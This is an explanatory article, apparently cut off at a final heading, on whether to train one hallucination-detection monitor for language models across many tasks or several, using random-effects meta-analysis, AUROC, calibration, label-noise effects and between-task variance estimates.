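# One uncertainty monitor or several: deciding whether to pool tasks when detecting language model errors

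## What an uncertainty monitor does and why tasks complicate it

An uncertainty monitor scores each output of a language model by how likely it is to be wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not its content is correct. Researchers call false or unsupported statements hallucinations, and a monitor that looks for them is a hallucination detector. Operators use the scores to withhold doubtful answers, send them to a human reviewer or attach a warning.

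A monitor uses an error signal, any measurable quantity that may differ between right and wrong outputs. How well a signal works can depend on the task. A task is a set of inputs with one kind of output and one rule for what counts as an error, such as answering trivia questions or translating contracts. A developer with labelled errors from twenty tasks could train one monitor on all of them, train a separate monitor for each, or choose something in between. The right choice depends largely on how much the relationship between signal and error varies across tasks. Random-effects meta-analysis, which statisticians in education and medicine developed to combine results from many separate studies, also suits this problem.

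### The main error signals

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts uncertainty signals into four types: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the model's assessment of its own answer, and internal activations.

Token probabilities are the simplest signal of a model's uncertainty. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Asked for the capital of France, a model may put 0.98 on "Paris". Asked for the birthplace of a minor poet, it may spread its probability evenly over four towns. This spread is measured by entropy, which is close to zero in the first case and 2 bits in the second. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer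 gets longer, so developers usually average over the tokens. Even after averaging, token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both answers name the same city.

Measuring disagreement between repeated samples avoids this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times, grouped answers that entail each other, and computed the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in one group, so the entropy stays low. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, which raised the entropy.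 The method requires several generations per question, and the grouping can go wrong. For a question about the launch of a television service, the software treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and so reported uncertainty where there was none. More seriously, resampling cannot expose a mistake the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception in its training data.

Stated confidence takes less computation. The developer asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, so a reply of "Canberra, 95" expresses high confidence. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to the token "True". Both methods need only a short extra prompt, but the rating may carry the same biases as the answer.

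A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A developer might record the activations behind 2,000 trivia answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a classifier that predicts the mark for new answers. This requires labels as well as access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for many commercial models. Newer detectors are still compared against all of these families. For example, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses token entropy, semantic entropy, self-consistency and a hidden-state probe as baselines.

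### From signal to alarm

The monitor turns one or more signals into a single score and raises an alarm for any output that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Three quantities describe how well the monitor works.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well uncertainty scores rank wrong outputs above right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC covers every threshold, so it can't be used to choose one.

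A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match actual error rates, so that about 30% of the outputs to which it gives a 30% chance of error are wrong. A monitor can rank outputs well and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models for predicting cardiovascular disease that had nearly the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776) in a validation on two million British patients. One was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of a 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the other selected 206.

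How far an operator can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of a task's outputs that are wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of wrong outputs and also flags 20% of right ones. If half of a task's 1,000 outputs are wrong, the monitor raises 500 alarms, 400 of them correct. If only 5% are wrong, it raises 230 alarms, 40 of them correct. The monitor ranks outputs equally well in both cases, but in the second a reviewer would soon stop reading the alarms because most of them are false.

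### Why developers want a single monitor

A chatbot user may ask for a translation, a tax calculation and a summary within ten minutes, and only the wording of the prompt shows that the task has changed. An operator with a separate monitor for each task would need a reliable way to decide which one applies, and would have no monitor for a task that nobody foresaw.

The other reason to pool tasks is the work of labelling. Somebody has to check each output against a reference, and a long answer can contain many claims to check. To test their method on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues labelled 150 claims about 21 people by hand. Tasks with few errors need the most labelling. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event (here, an error) and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. On a task with a 5% error rate, a developer would have to check about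 4,000 outputs to find 200 errors, and then do the same for the next task. Pooling lets the developer use labels from other tasks when one task has few.

Borrowing helps only if the other tasks are informative, and the same signal can perform very differently on different tasks. Kang and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school-level maths problems, using two models. The table gives the AUROC for five of these methods. "Self-Detection" rephrases each question five times and measures how much the answers disagree.

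| Signal | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| Self-Detection | 0.780 | 0.556 | 0.799 | 0.736 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.815 | not available | not available |

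On Llama 3 8B, Self-Detection is a useful signal for trivia but close to chance for maths. The gap of 0.22 is far too large to be explained by which 1,000 questions were in the set. Results also depend on the model, since P(True) is weaker on maths than on trivia for Llama but stronger for GPT-4o-mini. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but they do show that a developer cannot assume a score tracks errors equally well across tasks and models. The probe holds up best in this comparison, though trained detectors have often lost accuracy on tasks outside their training data.

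### Three ways in which tasks can differ

A monitor may work well on one task and poorly on another for different reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

Tasks can differ in their base rate of error. If a model gets 5% of trivia questions wrong and 40% of legal citations, then the same score should translate into a higher probability of error for a citation. The developer can correct for this by shifting all the probabilities for that task up or down. This is a form of recalibration, which changes the probability attached to each score but keeps that task's outputs in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a similar shift as the starting point when a medical model is applied to a new population, with a full refit if the new sample is large enough.

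Tasks can also differ in the usual level and spread of the signal. A sentence has many correct translations, so token entropy may be high even when the translation is good, whereas a yes-or-no answer allows little variation. Suppose correct translations typically score 2.0 and wrong ones 3.0, while correct yes-or-no answers score 0.2 and wrong ones 0.8. A single threshold of 1.5 would flag nearly every translation and hardly any yes-or-no answers, although the signal separates right from wrong within each task. Scoring each output relative to its own task fixes this, and a developer can measure a task's usual level without labels. But a task's average entropy may be high because the model makes many mistakes on it, and subtracting the average then removes some of the evidence of those mistakes.

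Recalibration cannot fix a difference between tasks in how the signal relates to error. With an AUROC of 0.556 on maths, Self-Detection gives right and wrong answers almost the same scores, and remapping those scores will not separate them. The relationship could even reverse. On questions built around popular misconceptions, a model might repeat the same wrong answer every time and waver on the questions it gets right. Disagreement would then indicate correct answers, and a monitor trained on ordinary trivia would tend to flag correct answers and miss errors. Labels from the misconception task would reveal the reversal and let the developer flip the sign of the signal there, but the developer would then in effect have built a separate monitor.

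Clinical researchers already measure these differences separately. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) studied one model of death within a year among 14,857 heart-failure patients at 90 hospitals in Ontario. For a patient with the same reference characteristics, the baseline risk ranged from about 17% to 29% across the middle 95% of hospitals. But of the nine predictors that the researchers could test individually, only low blood sodium had an effect that clearly varied between hospitals. One model with a local correction for baseline risk would therefore work well for such hospitals. This approach may not work as well for language tasks. Hospitals treating the same disease have far more in common than translation and arithmetic do, and the AUROCs above show that the link between uncertainty and error can almost disappear.

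### Complete pooling, separate monitors and partial pooling

Complete pooling means fitting one monitor to all tasks as if they were a single task. Statisticians use "no pooling" to mean fitting a separate monitor to each task, using only that task's data. Partial pooling fits the tasks' monitors together but lets each one differ from the average as much as its task's data support.

The standard teaching example concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models*, by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill, uses 919 measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota. Complete pooling ignores the differences between counties, so it can't identify the dangerous ones. Separate estimates exaggerate the differences. Lac Qui Parle County, for example, gets the highest estimate in the state based on only two houses. Partial pooling moves that estimate most of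 the way back towards the state average and leaves counties with many measurements roughly where they were. A monitor fitted to a task with a dozen labelled errors has much the same problem as the separate estimate for Lac Qui Parle, because it is based on so little data.

Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, checked the three approaches by predicting measurements for houses left out of the fit. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.84 for complete pooling, 0.86 for separate estimates and 0.79 for partial pooling, a modest gain. The gain was larger when whole counties were left out. The error then fell from 0.50 with complete pooling to 0.40 with partial pooling, in a model that also used a soil-uranium reading for each county. Separate estimates could not be included in this second comparison because a county with no measurements has no estimate, and neither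 does a task with no labels.

### Treating tasks as studies

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from separate studies of one question. The statistician Gene Glass coined the word in 1976, and for its first decade the method was used mainly in the social sciences. The random-effects form assumes that the studies do not all share one true effect. In *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials Revisited*, DerSimonian and Laird (2015) recall taking the idea from earlier work by William Cochran and first applying it to studies of coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test. They brought it to medicine in 1986 with *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*, which re-examined eight published reviews, most of which had averaged their trials without checking whether the treatment worked equally well in each. In five of the nine sets of trials, the treatment's effect apparently differed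 between trials. Their model splits each trial's result into a true effect, which may differ from trial to trial, and sampling error, which arises because each trial has a limited number of patients. The analyst then estimates the average true effect and how much the true effects vary.

A task can be treated like a trial in a meta-analysis because it has the same parts. The labelled outputs correspond to the patients, the strength of the link between signal and error is the effect, and a small set of labels makes the estimate noisy. Neither tasks nor trials are drawn at random from a population, but Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argue in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that random sampling is not required. The analyst needs exchangeability, the judgement that the effects are probably similar but not identical, with no grounds for saying in advance which will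 be larger. A developer who has no reason to expect token entropy to work better on medical questions than on legal ones can make that judgement. If there is good reason to expect arithmetic to behave differently from translation, the judgement holds only within groups of tasks, which is the case for a few grouped monitors. Trials recruit different patients, whereas the tasks usually share one language model, so the findings apply to that model and may not apply to its successor. The statistics are well established, but nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on hallucination detectors yet, so their use for this purpose rests on the analogy with trials.

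The analogy does offer a useful warning that an average can hide how much results vary. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials, which agreed with one another, to 80 invented studies with wildly different effects, constructed so that both sets had the same average effect and standard error. Detector papers commonly report such averages. In the semantic-entropy experiments, for instance, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. That is good evidence that semantic entropy is the better signal overall, but a developer deciding whether to pool also needs to know the spread around the mean. Meta-analysts report this spread as a between-task variance (τ²), a share of variation beyond sampling noise (I²) and a prediction interval for the next task.

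## Measuring the same effect in every task

A meta-analysis of tasks needs an effect size for the link between signal and error in each task, and a standard error, which expresses how far that estimate could be off. Effect sizes can be compared only if they measure the same thing in every task, so a developer first has to decide what the tasks are, what counts as an error, and which monitor to test. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) computed one effect size for each of 126 combinations of language model and agent software, instead of merging all 64,380 runs of the software agents.

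### Defining the tasks

The developer should decide what counts as a separate task before looking at any effect sizes. Merging tasks because they gave similar results, or splitting off those with unusual results, would change the variation that the analysis is supposed to estimate.

A task that mixes easy and hard inputs can make a monitor look better than it is. A medical example is the model in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (Park, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which predicts whether drug treatment will clear a breast tumour before surgery. Its AUROC averaged 0.792 over nine groups of patients, but only 0.699, 0.669 and 0.762 within the three molecular subtypes. Part of the overall figure probably comes from telling the subtypes apart, because the model receives information about the subtype and some subtypes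 respond to treatment more often than others. A "question answering" task made of easy trivia and hard chemistry would inflate a monitor's score in the same way.

The problem can even arise within a single question, if the model answers it several times. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and many detectors score exactly 50% on this test because they give one score per question, as semantic entropy does. An operator can still use such a score to decide which questions to send to a reviewer, but not to pick the best of five answers to one question.

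Each task also needs enough errors and enough correct outputs. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.932 for one method on commonsense questions, with a 95% interval from 0.883 to 0.976, but only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong. The interval comes from resampling the same five errors, so it doesn't account for kinds of error missing from the sample. Ma and colleagues required at least five successes and five failures, which is enough to compute an estimate but not to make it precise.

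### Fixing the error label

Instead of checking answers by hand, researchers usually have an automated judge label them. The judge may be another language model or a rule that measures word overlap with a reference answer. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 checked it against human judgement.

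A judge's mistakes can create differences between tasks where none exist. The simplest case is a judge that errs at random, without regard to the uncertainty score. Let *p* be the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong, and *q* the share of outputs labelled right that are really wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes label noise in these terms. Now draw one output labelled wrong and one labelled right. Both labels are correct with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and both are incorrect, so that the pair is swapped, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Otherwise the two outputs are really of the same kind, and the score can only rank them by chance. Adding these cases together gives

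observed AUROC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in two tasks, and the judge mislabels 10% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. In a task where half the outputs are wrong, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, so the observed AUROC is 0.74. In a task with 1,000 outputs and 100 errors, the judge labels 90 real errors and 90 correct outputs as wrong. Half the outputs it labels wrong are therefore right, and the observed AUROC drops to 0.65. The gap of 0.09 is due entirely to the difference in base rates. Base rates differ even more in *HalluScan*, from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

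Judges also make mistakes that correlate with the signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the judge and the signal shifts the AUROC in one direction, with answer length as its main example. If a signal tends to be higher for long answers and the judge tends to mark long answers wrong, the AUROC rises even if neither tendency has anything to do with whether the answers are true. This bias would affect a biography task but not a trivia task with one-word answers, which don't vary in length.

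Ilia and Aziz measured the combined effect on answers that people had also labelled. They tested four language models on 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. They grouped the judges by F1 score, which measures agreement with the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Good judges scored above 0.7, and medium judges scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The table gives the AUROC for two signals, averaged over the judges in each group.

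| Signal and model | Labels | TriviaQA | AmbigQA (ambiguous) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted answer probability, Qwen 7B | Human | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| | Good judges | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| | Medium judges | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 8B | Human | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| | Good judges | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| | Medium judges | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Medium judges tripled the first gap and more than doubled the second, and good judges reversed the first. Random mistakes tend to pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.80 suggests that the judges' mistakes were correlated with the signal. Each figure is based on only 100 answers, and a group may contain different judges on each dataset, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little. But the distortions are as large as the differences between tasks a developer would be trying to measure.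 They can also hide real differences, because the most informative signals tended to lose the most AUROC. For Llama 8B, for example, stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.92 with human labels to 0.70 with medium judges.

Using one judge everywhere therefore does not make the labels comparable. The developer should label a sample by hand in every task and compute the effect size with both the hand labels and the judge's labels. Ilia and Aziz recommend this over the F1 score because judges with similar F1 scores ranked the signals quite differently. They found that a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good judges from poor ones. Human labels have limits too, since chance-corrected agreement between two annotators was 0.88 on trivia but 0.75 on the ambiguous questions.

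### Freezing the monitor

The developer must measure the effect in every task with the same monitor, without refitting anything between tasks. The developer must therefore fix the monitor's weights, the layer a probe reads, the number of answers sampled, the wording of any prompt and the direction of the score.

The most common mistake is to train a separate probe on each task and put the resulting AUROCs into the meta-analysis. Suppose errors on trivia shift a model's activations by two standard deviations in one direction, and errors on arithmetic shift them equally far in a perpendicular direction. A probe trained on either task reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on that task, so a meta-analysis would find no variation between the two. Yet the trivia probe is no better than guessing on arithmetic, and a single probe pointing halfway between the two directions reaches only 0.84 on each task. If the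 two directions were opposite, no single linear probe could beat chance on both. Equal AUROCs from separate probes show that errors can be detected on each task, but not that one probe can detect them on every task.

Milder versions of the mistake are easy to miss. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.937, 0.963 and 0.951 for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, using the best layer for each (14, 12 and 13). These figures are good evidence that the activations carry information about errors in all three datasets, but they don't show how well one probe at one layer would do on all three.

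Choosing the direction of the score separately for each task is also a form of refitting. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence signals on models that accept text, images, audio and video. One signal was self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one. On audio questions, its AUROC was 0.724 for MiniCPM-o 4.5 but 0.451 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was slightly more likely to be right when its sampled answers agreed less. Flipping the sign to get 0.549 would hide this reversal, the finding that matters most for pooling, so the analysis needs to include values below 0.5 unchanged.

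Cross-validation also produces several monitors. The developer splits a task into, say, five parts and scores each part with a monitor trained on the other four, so the task's scores come from five fits that may not share a scale. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), one detector ranked first on long-text questions with an AUROC of 0.731 when AUROC was computed within each part and then averaged. When all the scores went into one calculation, its AUROC was 0.688 and it no longer ranked first.

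A raw signal such as token entropy needs no training, so freezing it only means fixing its settings. For a trained monitor, it is cleanest to train on one set of tasks and measure effects on another. Park and colleagues did the equivalent with patient cohorts, developing their model on 1,080 patients from five cohorts and then computing one AUROC in each of nine others. The AUROCs ranged from 0.658 to 0.880. If some tasks in the analysis also supplied training data, the monitor will tend to do better on those, even when the developer tests it on fresh outputs. The analysis would then mix differences between tasks with the effect of having trained on some of them.

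### Choosing an effect size

AUROC is a natural effect size because it does not depend on the signal's unit, but it is awkward to average because it cannot exceed 1. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated a medical model whose predictor mattered more in some populations than in others. When the typical AUROC was around 0.9, values could fall much further than they could rise, so their distribution was skewed, but standard random-effects analysis assumes a normal distribution. The logit, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), has no upper limit, and using it removed most of the skew in the simulations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.8 into 1.39 and 0.95 into 2.94.

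The original scale sometimes fits better than the logit. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied deaths after head injury at 35 European hospitals and found that the untransformed values were closer to a bell curve. Snell and colleagues reply that with only a few dozen studies, it is hard to tell the shape of the true effects from sampling noise. The logit is a sensible default, and a developer can repeat the analysis on the original scale as a check. If a small task has an AUROC of exactly 1, the logit is infinite and the task needs more labels.

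The standardised mean difference, *d*, is the average signal for wrong outputs minus the average for right ones, divided by the standard deviation within the two groups. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, showed how it relates to AUROC when the signal follows a bell curve in each group:

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A *d* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. In simulations the formula was accurate up to an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9 and less so for skewed signals. Token entropy is often skewed, with many values near zero and a few large ones. A few extreme outputs can change *d* considerably but have little influence on AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores.

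The logistic slope, β, is the change in the log-odds of error for each unit of the signal. Log-odds are ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) for a probability of error *r*, so even odds correspond to 0 and a 73% chance of error to 1. If the signal has the same standard deviation σ among right and wrong outputs, Austin and Steyerberg's formula becomes

AUROC = Φ(σβ / √2).

The same slope therefore produces a higher AUROC in a task where the signal varies more. The table shows four invented tasks in which half the outputs are wrong.

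| Task | Mean signal, right | Mean signal, wrong | Standard deviation | *d* | AUROC | Slope per unit | Chance of error at a signal of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Trivia | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 92% |
| Arithmetic | 2.0 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Summaries | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 27% |

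Translation and trivia have the same AUROC, but an extra unit of signal raises the log-odds of an error twice as much in trivia. Arithmetic has the same slope as translation but a lower AUROC, because its signal varies less. Summaries match translation on all three effect sizes, yet a signal of 3.5 means a 73% chance of error in a translation and 27% in a summary. That difference appears only in the intercept of the logistic regression, so the developer should record the intercept as well as the slope.

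The slopes are comparable because all four tasks use the same unit. Analysts often standardise a variable before a regression, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the developer did this separately in each task, translation, trivia and summaries would become identical, and the analysis would find that one monitor suits all three. But a deployed monitor receives the raw value of 3.5, and its result would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Ghinassi and colleagues rescaled the scores on each part of their benchmark to run from 0 to 1 before measuring calibration, and they acknowledge that a practitioner could not do this at deployment. Rescaling by task is legitimate if it is part of the frozen monitor, but then the developer must fix the constants in advance and the operator must be able to tell which task each output belongs to.

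The effect can be measured in any unit that is the same in every task. Park and colleagues use a 0.1-unit increase in their model's score in every cohort, and report that the odds of a complete response rise by a factor of 1.46 for each such increase, after adjustment for clinical variables. For a monitor that outputs probabilities, a convenient unit is the log-odds of its own prediction. The slope, called the calibration slope, is then 1 if the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. Snell and colleagues found that the distribution of this slope was close to normal in all their simulations, so it needs no transformation.

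A developer deciding whether to pool needs both the logit AUROC and the slope with its intercept. The AUROC measures how well the frozen monitor ranks outputs within a task, and the slope and intercept show whether a given score corresponds to the same risk of error in each task. The standardised mean difference adds little, but it lets the developer include published results that give only means and standard deviations.

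### Why AUROC on merged data misleads

A single AUROC computed over the outputs of all tasks can look good even if the score can't separate wrong outputs from right ones within any task. Take two tasks with 1,000 outputs each, an easy one with 10% errors and a hard one with 50%. Suppose the uncertainty score is 1 for every output of the easy task and 2 for every output of the hard task. Within each task all outputs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The merged data contain 600 wrong outputs and 1,400 right ones, which form 840,000 pairs. The wrong output has the higher score in 450,000 of these pairs and ties in 340,000, so the merged AUROC is about 0.74.

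| Wrong output from | Right output from | Pairs | Credit | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 90,000 | Half (tie) | 45,000 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 250,000 | Half (tie) | 125,000 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 450,000 | Full | 450,000 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 50,000 | None | 0 |

The merged AUROC is 620,000 / 840,000, or 0.74. It is above the chance level of 0.5 only because the hard task has both higher scores and more errors.

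Merging can also hide a good signal. In the earlier example, translations score 2.0 if correct and 3.0 if wrong, while yes-or-no answers score 0.2 and 0.8. If every output gets exactly these scores, the signal is perfect within each task. But if 10% of the translations and 50% of the yes-or-no answers are wrong, with 1,000 outputs of each, the merged AUROC is 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

Comparisons between tasks have some use, because a reviewer with one queue for everything would do well to start with the hard task's outputs. But a list of error rates by task would give the same order without a monitor. Van Klaveren and colleagues argue that a model doctors use to choose among one hospital's patients should be judged by how well it ranks patients within that hospital. Their head-injury model had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and an average of 0.77 within hospitals.

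Ghinassi and colleagues make the same case for language models. Their benchmark has 3,730 questions in four parts, and accuracy ranges from roughly 40% on open-ended questions that combine sound and images to over 80% on purely visual ones. Most pairs of a right and a wrong answer therefore come from different parts, and any score that is generally higher on the easier parts tends to rank the right answer above the wrong one. With Gemini's answers, a measure of how widely the sampled answers are spread had the best AUROC on the merged data, 0.637. Averaged over the four parts, its AUROC was 0.602, while a score for how well the reasoning matches the sound and images reached 0.610. For MiniCPM, one form of stated confidence fell from 0.698 on the merged data to 0.656 when averaged over the parts. These shifts are much smaller than in the invented example, but large enough to change which method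 ranks first.

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, found a wider spread. They tested a commercial model that returns probabilities for multiple-choice answers without generating text, using 6,020 questions from ten datasets on hazardous knowledge and laboratory biology. The model's highest probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.820 when the datasets were merged. On single datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 for laboratory protocols to 0.86 for DNA and protein sequences. They say the merged figure overstates the model's performance. The published dataset sizes and accuracies imply that about four-fifths of all right–wrong pairs match a right answer from one dataset with a wrong answer from another. The ten AUROCs average 0.745, or 0.79 when weighted by the number of questions, so a developer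 who saw only the 0.820 would expect better error detection than the model provides on most of the datasets. Part of the spread is noise, since the protocol dataset has only 108 questions.

### Standard errors and shared prompts

The standard errors determine how much of the spread between tasks the meta-analysis attributes to chance. If they are too small, the analysis counts noise as real variation, and pooling looks riskier than it is.

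The bootstrap gives a standard error for any of the effect sizes above. For a task with 500 prompts, the developer draws 500 prompts at random with replacement and computes the logit AUROC or slope on that sample. After 2,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. The monitor stays frozen throughout, as in *PARALLAX* (2026), which resamples the test set without refitting the probe. If a published study gives only the standard error of an AUROC, dividing it by AUROC × (1 − AUROC) gives an approximate standard error on the logit scale. For an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.02, the result is 0.125.

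The variation between repeated training runs doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, because all the runs use the same questions. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the standard error of the AUROC was at most 0.006 across training runs but 0.007 to 0.016 when the questions were resampled. Ghinassi and colleagues found that the uncertainty from the choice of questions was about ten times the variation between runs.

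The unit to resample is the prompt together with all its answers. Five answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than answers to five questions. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard formula from survey research for the resulting loss, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,000 answers are worth about 333 independent ones.

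Questions can also come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for accuracy on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled. The same reasoning holds for AUROC, so the developer should resample whole passages or problems. This works poorly with few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, below which the usual corrections for grouped data are too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the textbook formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

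Dependence between effect sizes is a separate problem. A developer who tests three language models on ten tasks obtains thirty effect sizes but has only ten tasks. Miller notes that the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models, so an unlucky draw of questions can shift the effects for all three. The same happens when the developer tries several prompt wordings on one set of questions. Treating the thirty results as independent studies would make the average effect look more certain than it is. The precedent from software agents is open to this objection, because all 126 combinations were tested on problems from the same benchmark.

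The simplest solution is to analyse one model with one prompt wording, since a monitor usually covers a single model. To include several models, a developer can average their effects within each task and bootstrap the average, using the same resampled questions for every model in each repetition. To keep the models separate, the developer can use a multilevel meta-analysis, which estimates the variation between tasks separately from the variation between models within a task. This analysis needs the correlations between the models' sampling errors, which can be estimated from the same bootstrap.

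## Estimating how much tasks differ

Once each task has an effect size and a standard error, the developer can estimate how much of the spread between tasks is real. Sampling noise makes the observed effects vary more than the true ones, so Higgins and colleagues advise against predicting a new effect from a histogram of observed effects. Random-effects meta-analysis removes this noise and uses the remaining spread to predict the effect in an unlabelled task.

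### The random-effects model

The model treats the observed effect *y* in task *i* as the sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

The average effect across tasks is μ. The true effect for task *i* differs from μ by *u*ᵢ, and sampling error adds *e*ᵢ to its estimate. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The variance of *e*ᵢ is the squared standard error *s*ᵢ², which the analyst treats as known. The variance of *u*ᵢ is the between-task variance τ². Its square root, τ, is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as the effect. About two-thirds of tasks have a true effect within τ of the average.

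The estimate of τ² usually starts from a statistic called Cochran's Q. Each task gets the weight *v*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ², so that precise estimates count for more. With ȳ as the weighted mean of the effects,

Q = Σ*v*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)².

If all *K* tasks had the same true effect, Q would be around *K* − 1, its degrees of freedom. DerSimonian and Laird's method converts any excess into a variance:

τ² = (Q − (*K* − 1)) / (Σ*v*ᵢ − Σ*v*ᵢ² / Σ*v*ᵢ).

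A negative result counts as zero. I² expresses the same excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (*K* − 1)) / Q.

This is equivalent to τ² / (τ² + *s*²), where *s*² is a typical sampling variance for the tasks.

To estimate the average, the analyst adds τ² to each task's sampling variance and weights again:

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*s*ᵢ² + τ²), μ̂ = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

The new weights are much more even. Suppose one task has a standard error of 0.05 and another 0.20. The first task's weight is 16 times the second's under *v*ᵢ, but only 1.2 times under *w*ᵢ with a τ² of 0.217. The average therefore describes a typical task rather than a typical output, so if 90% of a chatbot's traffic is trivia, its users' experience may be quite different from μ̂.

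Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the main alternative for estimating τ². Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, give it as the solution of

τ² = Σ*w*ᵢ²[(*y*ᵢ − μ̂)² + 1/Σ*w*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ²] / Σ*w*ᵢ².

The weights depend on τ², so software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing. The tutorial *Interpreting Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis* (2025) treats REML as the current standard because the older DerSimonian–Laird estimate tends to be too low when studies are few or differ widely. The DerSimonian–Laird formula is still useful for checking a result by hand.

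### Intervals for the average and for the next task

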